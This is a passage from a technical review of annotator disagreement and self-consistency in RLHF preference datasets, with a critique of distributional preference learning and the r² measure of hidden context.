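| Significant preferences for both responses | 11% | 15% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

MultiPref appears more divided than HelpSteer2 under the main rule but less divided under the stricter one. Both percentages depend partly on the number of annotators, because a larger group is more likely to include two who disagree. If each annotator independently has an 80% chance of preferring the first response, the chance that at least two favour opposite responses is 32% with two annotators, 59% with four and 67% with five. To compare datasets fairly, an auditor can draw the same number of labels at random from each comparison. Kappa avoids this particular problem because it averages over pairs.

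Measured disagreement also depends on which version of a dataset an auditor uses. Nvidia's original HelpSteer2 release left out comparisons with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues put back. An auditor who used only the filtered comparisons would underestimate how much the annotators disagreed.

Confidence intervals should account for each person labeling many comparisons. Zhang and colleagues count 189 annotators in MultiPref, while *ResponseRank* (2025) gives 227. By either count, each annotator supplied about 200 labels on average. Resampling whole annotators keeps an unusual person's labels together. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *JudgmentBench* for 51 lawyers who compared legal documents. The lawyers agreed with the majority of their colleagues 66.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 61.8% to 70.7%.

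### Experts and crowdworkers

MultiPref's experts have a graduate degree in the relevant field, yet Jha found that the two experts labeling a comparison disagree 50.1% of the time. About half of the comparisons therefore have no expert majority without a tie-breaking rule. Jha's main analysis avoids such rules by using only the 2,885 comparisons (27.6%) on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these comparisons, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%. On MT-Bench, another public dataset, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable cases.

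These reversals do not prove that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Suppose everyone comes from one population and has an 80% chance of preferring the first response. When the two experts agree with each other and the two crowdworkers agree with each other, the pairs would still choose opposite winners 11% of the time by chance. Jha doesn't report such a baseline, but an auditor can calculate one from comparisons that split two against two. If group membership makes no difference, the experts will be on the same side in a third of those splits. A share well above a third would be evidence that the groups differ.

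Once the split votes are included, the tie-breaking rule has a large effect:

| How Jha settled split votes | Labels differ | Winners reverse | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only unanimous groups | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Count a split as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
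| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The same 265 or so comparisons make up 2.5% of all 10,461 and 9.2% of the 2,885. The 29.8% results mostly from the rule. If one expert chooses A while the other expert and both crowdworkers choose B, the rule breaks the experts' tie in favor of A and records a reversal, even though three of the four people chose B. This happens often because B is the more common choice in MultiPref.

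### Why a stable ranking is weak evidence

Jha also ranked the six models in MultiPref by win rate, once with expert labels and once with crowd labels, and the rankings were identical. Reversals in opposite directions cancel in a model's win rate, and a rank changes only if the remaining shift is larger than the gap to the next model.

Changing from experts to crowdworkers shifted each model's win rate by 1.9 percentage points (one standard deviation), and the difference between two models' shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Jha then imagined more models spread evenly over the same range of win rates. The gaps shrink, the shifts stay the same size, and there are more neighbouring pairs that could swap:

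| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that the ranking changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | over 99.9% |

The third column follows from treating the shifts as normally distributed, and the last from treating neighbouring pairs as independent. The percentages are rough. Jha supports them by resampling the real data, which also changed the six-model ranking 28% of the time. But the real models are not evenly spaced, and the same formula gives about 61% for their actual gaps. The direction of the effect is much more reliable, since gaps of about 1 point are unlikely to survive shifts that typically differ by 2.6.

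Even a stable ranking would do little to reassure a developer training a reward model, because the reward model learns from individual comparisons. For example, if experts consistently prefer shorter answers to medical questions, a reward model can learn that pattern even if it has no net effect on any model's overall win rate.

### Easy and hard comparisons

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) argues that agreement also depends on how different the two responses are in quality. Its evidence includes one of the first RLHF papers, which compared summaries (Stiennon et al., 2020). Researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% when one came from a baseline model and the other was a human-written reference. Annotators agreed 72% of the time overall, or 77% when the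 paper used the majority of three. In Anthropic's early work, published in 2022, average agreement between researchers and crowdworkers was poor. These figures are only of historical interest because they describe much weaker models and different tasks.

Jha's results seem to contradict the effect of quality. Expert and crowd labels differed on 48.1% of comparisons between closely matched models, 50.3% in the middle group and 51.4% between the most unequal models. However, the gap between models is a crude measure of the gap between responses, because a strong model can give a poor answer to a particular prompt. The rates are also about twice the 23.6% found among unanimous groups, so they must include split votes settled by a tie-breaking rule, and that rule could hide a real effect.

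The strength of an annotator's preference is a guide to whether they will make the same choice again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same response in 73.9% of cases where they had first rated it "much better", and in 58.6% of cases where they had rated it "slightly better".

A developer can raise agreement by collecting easier comparisons, but this may not improve the reward model. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons. The set with a range of agreement levels produced the most accurate model, ahead of the set with the highest agreement, and the set with the lowest agreement produced the least accurate.

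### Choices compared with ratings

Developers often prefer pairwise choices because people use rating scales differently. One annotator's 3 may be another's 4, even if both would rank the responses the same way. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, compared the two formats by having 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings in both. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for rankings built from pairwise choices and 0.697 for those built from ratings. Pairwise choices still had the advantage when the researchers equalized the number of judgements.

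Yang and colleagues found a similar advantage for pairwise choices, using legal documents they had generated at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers' choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for scores based on a detailed list of criteria. But the better documents were usually longer. When they reversed which document was longer, the results suggested that length accounted for about 66% of the above-chance preference for better documents. Some of that effect may be legitimate, since a thorough legal answer often needs more space.

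For chatbot responses, it is less clear whether annotators agree more when they choose between two responses or when they rate each one separately. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 comparisons from Anthropic's data both ways, with two students per comparison. When the students could choose either response or neither, they gave the same answer 59% of the time. Preferences calculated from their separate ratings matched 54% of the time. If "neither" counts as compatible with any answer, ratings agreed more often than choices, at 86% versus 81%. The kappas were almost equal, at 0.40 for choices and 0.38 for ratings.

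The two formats also produced different lists of the most disputed comparisons, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. With just two annotators per comparison, chance alone would make the lists differ somewhat, so the format may not have caused all of the difference. Even so, an auditor can't assume that annotators would dispute the same comparisons in both formats.

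## Testing whether annotators agree with themselves

Agreement between annotators does not show whether any one of them would give the same answer twice. Researchers seldom check this. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a 2025 count which found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. An answer that depends on the time of day, the order of the responses or the phrasing of the question reflects hidden context.

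### Four tests for one annotator

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes four tests, each of which changes something that should not matter to a person with a settled preference.

In a retest, annotators see some items again later, and each annotator's score is the share of repeated items they answer the same way. On a 100-point scale, answers up to 15 points apart can count as the same. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a score near 50% on two-way choices as a sign that the annotator has no real preference. A careful annotator would also score about 50% if every repeated comparison were a near-tie, so the repeats should include some clear cases. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to find only the least consistent annotators. With 20 repeats, someone who answers by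 coin flip will match 14 or more of their earlier answers about 6% of the time.

An auditor can test whether annotators agree with themselves by rewording either the question or the prompt. For example, an annotator should give the same answer to "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" Adding "and complete" to one version would spoil the test by introducing a second criterion. The two kinds of rewording produce results that mean different things, because the reward model receives the prompt but not the question. The model can learn a reaction to a phrase in the prompt if all annotators share it, but a reaction to the question's wording is hidden context.

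Showing an annotator the same comparison twice, with the order of the responses swapped, reveals whether that person tends to choose the first or second response. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no such tendency overall, but opposite habits in different annotators could still cancel out.

**Different items on one value.** An annotator who marks down a response for revealing a neighbour's medical history should also mark down one that reveals a colleague's. Ghafouri and colleagues score this consistency as the correlation between one annotator's answers to different items on the same value. But if an auditor calculates that correlation over every ordered pair of *n* items, it equals −1/(*n*−1) whatever the annotator answered. The auditor should instead match each item in advance with one that deserves a similar answer, and calculate the correlation across those matched pairs.

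*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a related check that needs no repeated items. A person who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Annotators cannot pass by recalling an earlier answer, but the check is weak because someone who answers all three comparisons at random still produces a consistent order 75% of the time.

The rewording and order tests need a plain retest as a baseline, because some answers would have changed anyway. If annotators change 20% of their answers on a plain retest and 30% when the order is swapped, swapping the order accounts for only about 10 of those 30 percentage points.

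### What a changed answer can mean

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types, drawing on six decades of survey research.

The first is an answer that doesn't reflect a real opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same policy questions at different times, many of their answers were almost uncorrelated. People without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically.

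Other answers express a preference the person constructs on the spot. People judge a treatment differently when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. They may also choose one option over another and then give the rejected option the higher score. The political scientist John Zaller proposed that such reversals happen because people hold many relevant considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind.

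A measurement artefact comes from the task itself, as when an annotator misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the response. The remaining type is a genuine preference, which normally stays the same over time and when the question is reworded, fits the person's related views, and predicts what they do.

Ghafouri and colleagues link a failed retest to the absence of an attitude and a failed rewording test to a constructed preference. The link is loose because a person who constructs a new preference each time can also fail a retest, and the researchers acknowledge that repeating a question alone cannot separate the two types.

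A changed answer can also be an improvement. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Annotators' first scores had barely correlated with one another. The two annotators' second scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first scores. Perhaps both had come to understand the criterion in the same way. An auditor would have been wrong to treat their changed answers as a lack of opinion.

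### How often similar prompts got different ratings

Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms includes planned retests, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts that the same annotator had happened to rate. They found these pairs using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
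|---|---|---|
| What annotators rated | Responses, from "Terrible" to "Perfect" | Harmfulness of prompts |
| Minimum similarity (1 = identical) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of judgements | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 19.9% | 35.7% |

Both percentages overstate the problem. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the annotator may have given different ratings because the responses were different. An appendix reports a rate of 54.9% for a much wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs. But PRISM participants rated up to four models' responses to each opening prompt, so this pool probably contains many pairs of different responses to the same prompt, which people ought to rate differently.

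The 673 PluriHarms judgements cover only seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt more harmful than the other. In a later analysis, they count 106 judgements as correct because the annotator rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. Those 106 make up 44% of the 240 differences counted in the 35.7% figure.

An embedding threshold is a poor way to find equivalent prompts in this dataset. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, telling it to keep the topic constant while varying the risk as much as possible. They then kept at most two versions of each starting prompt. Two prompts can therefore be similar because they share a topic, even though they were written to deserve different ratings.

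### Identical text with different ratings

The PRISM analysis becomes more convincing when it is limited to the same annotator, prompt, response and model. This leaves 44 cases, with differences of 15 to 90 points and an average of 35. Ghafouri and colleagues assigned each to one of their four types:

| Type | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | "Hello", answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?": 10, 50 and 100 |
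| Constructed on the spot | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A response that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | A response agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

It's hard to imagine a preference that would justify rating the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. But an annotator could see the neutral answer about Kanye West as balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

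The researchers assigned these labels by reading the content, because all 44 cases failed the same test and so it could not sort them. They considered features such as the type of content and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. All 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, went into the "no real attitude" category, partly because the researchers had reasoned that such exchanges give people nothing to have a preference about.

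The 57% is also a share of large inconsistencies, not of all ratings. It is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 70% if the cases are independent. They may not be, because an annotator who rated one greeting three times produces three pairs and could account for three of the 25 cases.

Some of the 44 may not be retests. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, explain that after the opening turn, participants rated two responses sampled from the same model. The two could be identical, so a participant could rate the same response twice in one turn. Kirk and colleagues found that a participant's ratings of identical responses to the same prompt differed by 5.8 points on average. That average includes small differences, which Ghafouri and colleagues deliberately excluded.

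The rating method also adds noise. PRISM participants moved a slider without seeing a number, so they could not deliberately repeat an earlier score. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe include a rating of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some annotators may not have moved it. An auditor could check this in the interface's records.

### Similar requests in different words

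To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used the three PluriHarms pairs that they judged equivalent. Across 281 judgements, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm ratings | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
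| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One annotator rated the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. The average ratings also differ by 15 points, so annotators as a group found the first prompt more harmful. They may have reacted to its wording or noticed a real difference, since the first mentions ignoring alarms and the second mentions maximizing power. The app prompts have almost equal averages, so the large individual changes went in both directions.

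Without a retest using the same wording, nobody can tell how much of this is due to wording. Even if wording had no effect, random error with a standard deviation of about 15 points in each rating would make 16.7% of pairs differ by more than 30 points.

In the other four pairs, annotators clearly reversed the expected order in 7.9% of judgements, rating the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. One annotator gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that independent checks would make the results more reliable.

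They also surveyed 15 people, and about 13% (two people) changed a rating by at least 15 points when the wording changed. That is hard to reconcile with their other result, that the average rating shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs of prompts tested.

### From ratings to preference labels

Both datasets contain ratings, while most reward models learn from comparisons. If an annotator rates two responses 90 and 60 today, then 70 and 40 tomorrow, both ratings have changed by 20 points but the annotator still prefers the same response. If the ratings were 62 and 60, a 3-point change in either one could reverse the preference. The percentages above therefore do not show how many preference labels would flip.

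*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offers more direct evidence, though from only ten people. Together they repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response in 68% of them. In the rest, they switched to the other response or to "about the same". The 95% interval is roughly 57% to 79%, and it would be wider if it accounted for each person giving several answers. The researchers then tested models only on comparisons where the annotator had called one response "much better", because weaker preferences were less stable.

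### Whether inconsistency changes harm labels

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistent annotators shift the overall result. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many ratings drawn at random from the same annotator}}$$

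A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Annotators with ratios above the median gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the rest, and the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined judgement more permissive.

However, this ratio doesn't measure self-contradiction. An annotator who rates five self-harm prompts 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 because they differ in danger will look less consistent than someone who rates all five 100. A strict annotator whose ratings cluster near the top of the scale will tend to get a low ratio, so the measure itself may produce part of the link between consistency and severity.

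The paper's main text reports that removing the less consistent annotators flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts, but the appendix gives a figure of 11%. In simulations that drew five annotators at a time, using only the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 labels, while using only the less consistent half flipped 11 labels. Together these make 28 flips, or 18.7%, so the main text appears to have added the two results.

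Some flips would occur even without any difference in consistency. Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, aiming for 64% at the three middle levels of harm, and small samples can easily produce different majorities on such prompts. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many of the 17 flips are due to chance, but the paper doesn't report one.

Among 97 annotators, none of 14 demographic, behavioural and psychological measures had a statistically significant association with the ratio at the 5% level. A study of this size can miss small effects, but it gives no support for screening annotators by background. The ratio varied more than four times as much between themes as between annotators, so an auditor would learn more by checking which themes produce unstable answers.

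### The inattention objection

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that some annotators weren't paying attention. They note that PluriHarms excluded anyone who failed an attention check, and that the remaining annotators handled clear cases well, giving plainly harmful prompts an average of 92 and plainly harmless ones an average of 7. They say inattention should have affected those ratings too.

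Neither safeguard rules out occasional lapses. Someone who pays attention 90% of the time has a 73% chance of passing all three checks, but will rate about 15 of the 150 prompts carelessly. Occasional lapses may also have little effect on averages. If attentive annotators would average 95 on the harmful prompts, replacing 5% of the ratings with random ones would lower the average only to about 93.

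But lapses at that rate would put only about 5% of reworded pairs more than 30 points apart. That matches the Goldman Sachs pair, but the figures for the other two were 22% and 24%. Inattention alone is therefore unlikely to explain the PluriHarms results. Uncertainty about where a difficult prompt belongs on a 100-point scale is still a good explanation, but only a retest with identical wording could separate it from an effect of wording.

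The reply is weaker for PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes, while those on value-laden content were mostly constructed preferences, and they say inattention can't easily explain this pattern. But they used the type of content to assign those categories, so the pattern is not independent evidence.

### Why a consistent misreading passes every test

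Suppose a developer wants "helpful" to mean giving the user practical next steps, but one annotator takes it to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. When a user writes that they have just lost their job, the first annotator chooses the response with more facts about unemployment benefits, and the second chooses the more sympathetic one.

Each annotator will probably make the same choice next week, with the responses in the other order, or after a small change in wording. Each will also apply the same reading to a message about divorce or illness. Both annotators pass all four tests, although neither has judged what the developer wanted to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but their decision procedure still classifies any response that passes as a genuine preference, which is true in a sense, even though the preference is about a different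 question from the developer's.

The students in the Pell Grant example would pass too, although they disagree with each other because their needs differ, not because the instructions were unclear. Since persistent disagreement ($\tau$) is high in both cases, an auditor has to find out how annotators understood the criterion, for example by interviewing them.

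## Estimating hidden context with a reward model that outputs distributions

Many preference datasets contain one label per comparison and no annotator identities, so an auditor cannot calculate how often annotators contradict one another or themselves. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning (DPL) for such data. It trains a reward model to output a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide distribution means that the text alone did not predict the labels for that kind of response well. DPL needs no repeated labels because it pools evidence from many similar comparisons, but using it requires assumptions that the labels cannot confirm.

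### The mean-and-variance version

In the simpler version of DPL, the network outputs two numbers for each response $a$: a mean score $\bar r(a)$ and a spread $s(a)$, which is the standard deviation of the scores. The model treats every choice as two random draws. The annotator draws a score for each response from its own normal distribution and prefers the response with the higher draw. The difference between the draws is also normal, which gives

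$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\bar r(a)-\bar r(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The loss for a comparison that $a$ won is $-\log P(a \text{ beats } b)$, so training chooses the means and spreads that make the recorded labels most probable.

Suppose a response has a mean of 1, and its opponent has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If the response's own spread is 0, its predicted win rate is 84%. If its spread is 3, the predicted win rate falls to 62%, because the formula divides the difference in means by $\sqrt{10}$ instead of 1. The narrow distribution has a lower loss than the wide one when the response wins (0.17 against 0.47) but a higher loss when it loses (1.84 against 0.98). Training will favour the narrow distribution if such responses really win 84% of the time, and the wide one if they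 win 62%.

One win rate is not enough to establish a spread, since a response with a mean of 0.32 and no spread would also win 62% of the time. The two explanations make different predictions only when the response meets opponents of different strengths:

| Opponent's mean (spread 1) | Response with mean 1, spread 0 | Mean 1, spread 3 | Mean 0.32, spread 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 99.9% | 83% | 99% |
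| 0 | 84% | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 16% | 38% | 5% |

A response with a wide reward distribution loses to weak responses and beats strong ones more often than its mean reward would suggest. Lowering the mean cannot reproduce this pattern, in which the win rate depends less on the strength of the other response.

Real datasets seldom compare the same response with several others. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) found that most prompts in their training data had only one distinct pair of responses. From the labels for such a pair, one can estimate at most the gap between the mean rewards divided by their combined spread. The network estimates the gap and spread separately by giving similar texts similar outputs, so polite refusals of thousands of different requests can substitute for one refusal compared with thousands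 of other responses.

### The categorical version

The categorical version drops the normal curve. Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the network outputs the probability $p_i(a)$ that response $a$ has the value $u_i$. The chance that $a$ wins adds up every combination of values:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sum_i\sum_j p_i(a)\,p_j(b)\,w_{ij}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i$ is greater than $u_j$, 0 if $u_i$ is smaller, and ½ if they are equal. The loss is again the negative log probability of the recorded label.

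This version can represent annotators who split into two camps. If half of them value a response at 1 and half at 0, the response wins 50% of the time against every opponent whose values lie strictly between 0 and 1. A normal distribution can't represent this split, because it has a single peak and a response modeled with it always wins more often against weaker opponents.

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) criticize the mean-and-variance version for allowing only one peak and the categorical version for its coarse bins. Their model instead turns random noise into a score step by step. Repeating this produces a sample of scores whose distribution can have any number of peaks. When they compared these distributions with repeated human annotations, the multiple peaks were more pronounced where people disagreed more.

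Extra peaks are harder to interpret when a dataset has only preference labels. For such data, Wang and colleagues invent two target scores a fixed distance apart and assign the higher one to the preferred response. A type of response that wins half of its comparisons then receives both targets equally often. Its predicted distribution can therefore have two peaks even if every annotator chose at random.

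### Calculating the explained share

To summarize the whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues compare how much mean scores vary between responses with how much scores vary within one response:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\bar r(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\bar r(a)]+\mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]}$$

For the categorical version, $s(a)^2$ is the variance of the ten-value distribution. If the means have a variance of 4 across responses and the average variance within a response is 3.5, $r^2$ is 4/7.5, or 0.53. The visible text explains 53% of the variation in scores, and Siththaranjan and colleagues would attribute the other 47% to hidden context.

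*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han et al., 2026) proves that preference labels cannot determine the overall level or scale of the scores in the mean-and-variance version. Adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all means and spreads by the same positive number, leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Neither change affects $r^2$, so $r^2$ is a better summary than the average spread, which has no fixed unit.

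### Tests with known hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested DPL on synthetic data. The options were numbers between 0 and 1, and the hidden context was a coin flip. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number, while an option of 0.8 or more was worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on the coin. Every option's average worth therefore equaled its number. But an option just below 0.8 won about 90% of its comparisons, and one just above won about 45%. The ordinary model's scores closely followed these win rates, so it rated some of the best options about the same as options worth about 0.4. DPL gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8, whose worth depended on the coin.

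Even in this simple case, DPL's assumption of independent draws is wrong. One coin determines the values of both 0.85 and 0.95, so 0.95 wins when the coin is favourable and ties when it is not, for a win rate of 75%. Separate coins, as DPL assumes, would give 62.5%. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) explains that, in general, comparisons can identify the variance of the difference between two scores, but not how much each score varies or how much they vary together. If an annotator's mood raises or lowers both scores equally, it never changes the choice, so DPL cannot detect it.

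The test on real text used HH-RLHF, with its separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, on labels for each objective and on both together:

| Training labels | $r^2$, mean-and-variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

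Both versions have their lowest value for the combined labels, as expected if DPL detects the missing objective. DPL also makes it possible to score responses by the 1st percentile of their distributions instead of the mean, which cut the categorical model's rate of preferring unsafe responses from 32% to 13% with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

However, the experiment was easier than a typical audit. With the original labels, the objective was not really hidden, because most harmlessness prompts were deliberate attempts to elicit harmful behaviour and the models could infer the objective from the prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the original annotator, its labels matched the annotator's 63% of the time. The results show that DPL can detect a large, deliberately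 introduced conflict, but a real dataset may contain a much weaker one.

The models for a single objective also trained on their data twice, while those for the combined data trained on it once, so that all received about the same number of updates. Seeing labels twice makes them easier to memorize, which could raise $r^2$ for the single objectives. The published table has one value for each combination, without an interval, so it does not show how much of each gap could come from chance in training.

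### Why r² has no absolute scale

In the table, the mean-and-variance version has an $r^2$ of 0.53 for the labels that combine the two conflicting objectives, and the categorical version has the same $r^2$ for harmlessness alone. An auditor therefore can't use a general cut-off such as 0.6. The ratio of unexplained variance to the variance of the means also differs between versions. It is 7.2 times as large for the combined labels as for helpfulness alone in one version, and 2.5 times as large in the other.

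Part of the difference comes from how the categorical version was trained. To keep training stable, Siththaranjan and colleagues added a small reward for spreading probability across the ten values, which widens the distributions even when the labels don't justify it.

The spacing of the values also affects $r^2$, although the categorical loss depends only on their order. Suppose response A always has the lowest of three values, and response B has the middle or the highest value equally often. Then $r^2$ is 0.82 if the values are 1, 2 and 3, but 0.44 if they are 1, 2 and 10. B beats A every time in both cases, so no label could show which spacing is right.

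Differences between prompts cause a similar problem in the mean-and-variance version. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so raising the scores of all responses to one prompt by the same amount doesn't change the model's predictions. Suppose the means have a variance of 1 within prompts and the average variance within a response is also 1, so $r^2$ is 0.5. Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores, with a variance of 2 across prompts, raises $r^2$ to 0.75. An auditor can prevent this by subtracting each prompt's average score before calculating the variance of the means.

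The choice of responses can distort the comparison between datasets even when the reward model is right. In the earlier example, the variance was 3.5 within responses and 4 between their means. If a developer adds bad responses that everyone rejects, the variance of the means might rise to 12. Then $r^2$ rises from 0.53 to 0.77, although annotators are just as divided about the original responses. For this reason alone, a dataset that pairs responses from strong and weak models can look more consistent than one that pairs responses from two strong models. Scoring one fixed set of responses with every reward model removes this difference from the calculation, but the responses in each dataset still affect how its reward model is trained. Pukdee and colleagues showed that, in Bradley-Terry models, the pairs that occur most often have the most influence on the fit.

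Rankings of datasets may be more stable than the estimated values. *MixDPO* (2026) estimates how much the strength of preferences varies within a dataset, which is a different measure from $r^2$. Across the models tested, Community Alignment generally had the highest variance and HH-RLHF tended to have lower variance, but other details depended on the model and the mathematical form. HH-RLHF's low ranking does not contradict the DPL result, because that result depended on relabeling half the data. One version of *MixDPO* also requires strength to be positive, so it cannot represent annotators with opposite preferences.

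### What the unexplained share includes

Even an ordinary reward model implies an $r^2$ below 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which every response has a score distribution of the same fixed shape. Each distribution has a variance of about 1.64, so if the mean scores have a variance of 4, $r^2$ is 0.71. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the more common interpretation, in which the reward is deterministic and all the noise is in the annotator's choice. Both interpretations fit the labels equally well. DPL differs from Bradley-Terry by allowing some responses to have wider distributions than others.

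Predicting a spread as well as a mean often does little to improve accuracy. After training on the combined labels, Siththaranjan and colleagues' ordinary model chose the more helpful response 68.2% of the time, and their mean-and-variance model did so 68.4% of the time. Fang and colleagues also found that the two kinds of model performed comparably on four other datasets. Accuracy is a weak test of the spreads, though, because the predicted winner depends only on the means. A better test is whether letting the spread vary improves the predicted probabilities on held-out comparisons.

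DPL is also subject to the limits of anonymous binary data, which Saravanan and colleagues proved apply to any method. A wide distribution could reflect firm differences between annotators, momentary noise or hidden ties, so the auditor still doesn't know whether to look for groups of annotators or for inattention.

Some of the unexplained variation may not come from hidden context. If annotators always prefer the correct solution to a difficult mathematics problem but the reward model cannot identify it, the model cannot predict their labels and gives the solutions wide distributions, even though the annotators agree. A stronger model could predict those labels from the same text. Khorasani and colleagues similarly note that the scale they fit for each prompt may reflect uncertain annotators, a difficult or unclear task, or errors in the model. They also proved that, in direct preference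 optimization, differences in how much response lengths vary can produce different fitted scales even when annotation noise is the same.

### Separating hidden context from scarce data

A reward model can also be uncertain because it was trained on too few examples. Collecting more labels reduces this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty caused by hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that DPL is meant to measure only the uncertainty caused by hidden context. The distributions it fits to a finite dataset can still reflect both kinds.

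Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tested a close relative of DPL for each kind of uncertainty. They measured how much a response's distribution overlaps with others, because a spread of 3 matters little if the means are 30 apart. They imitated inconsistent labels by reversing the preference in a growing share of the training comparisons. Measured uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell, as it should, since a dataset with every label reversed is perfectly consistent. Uncertainty also rose for unfamiliar text, such as legal questions and Japanese, so a high value could mean conflicting labels or too little relevant data.

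Training several models can help separate these causes. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method that averages the models' distributions percentile by percentile. The variance of the averaged distribution measures the uncertainty that more data should not remove, and disagreement between the models at each percentile measures the uncertainty due to scarce data. Suppose five models give a response means of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4, each with a spread of 1. The first variance is then 1, and the variance due to scarce data is 0.18. The auditor first has to put the models on a common scale, for example by subtracting each prompt's average and dividing by the model's average spread, because the labels don't determine the units of each model's scores.

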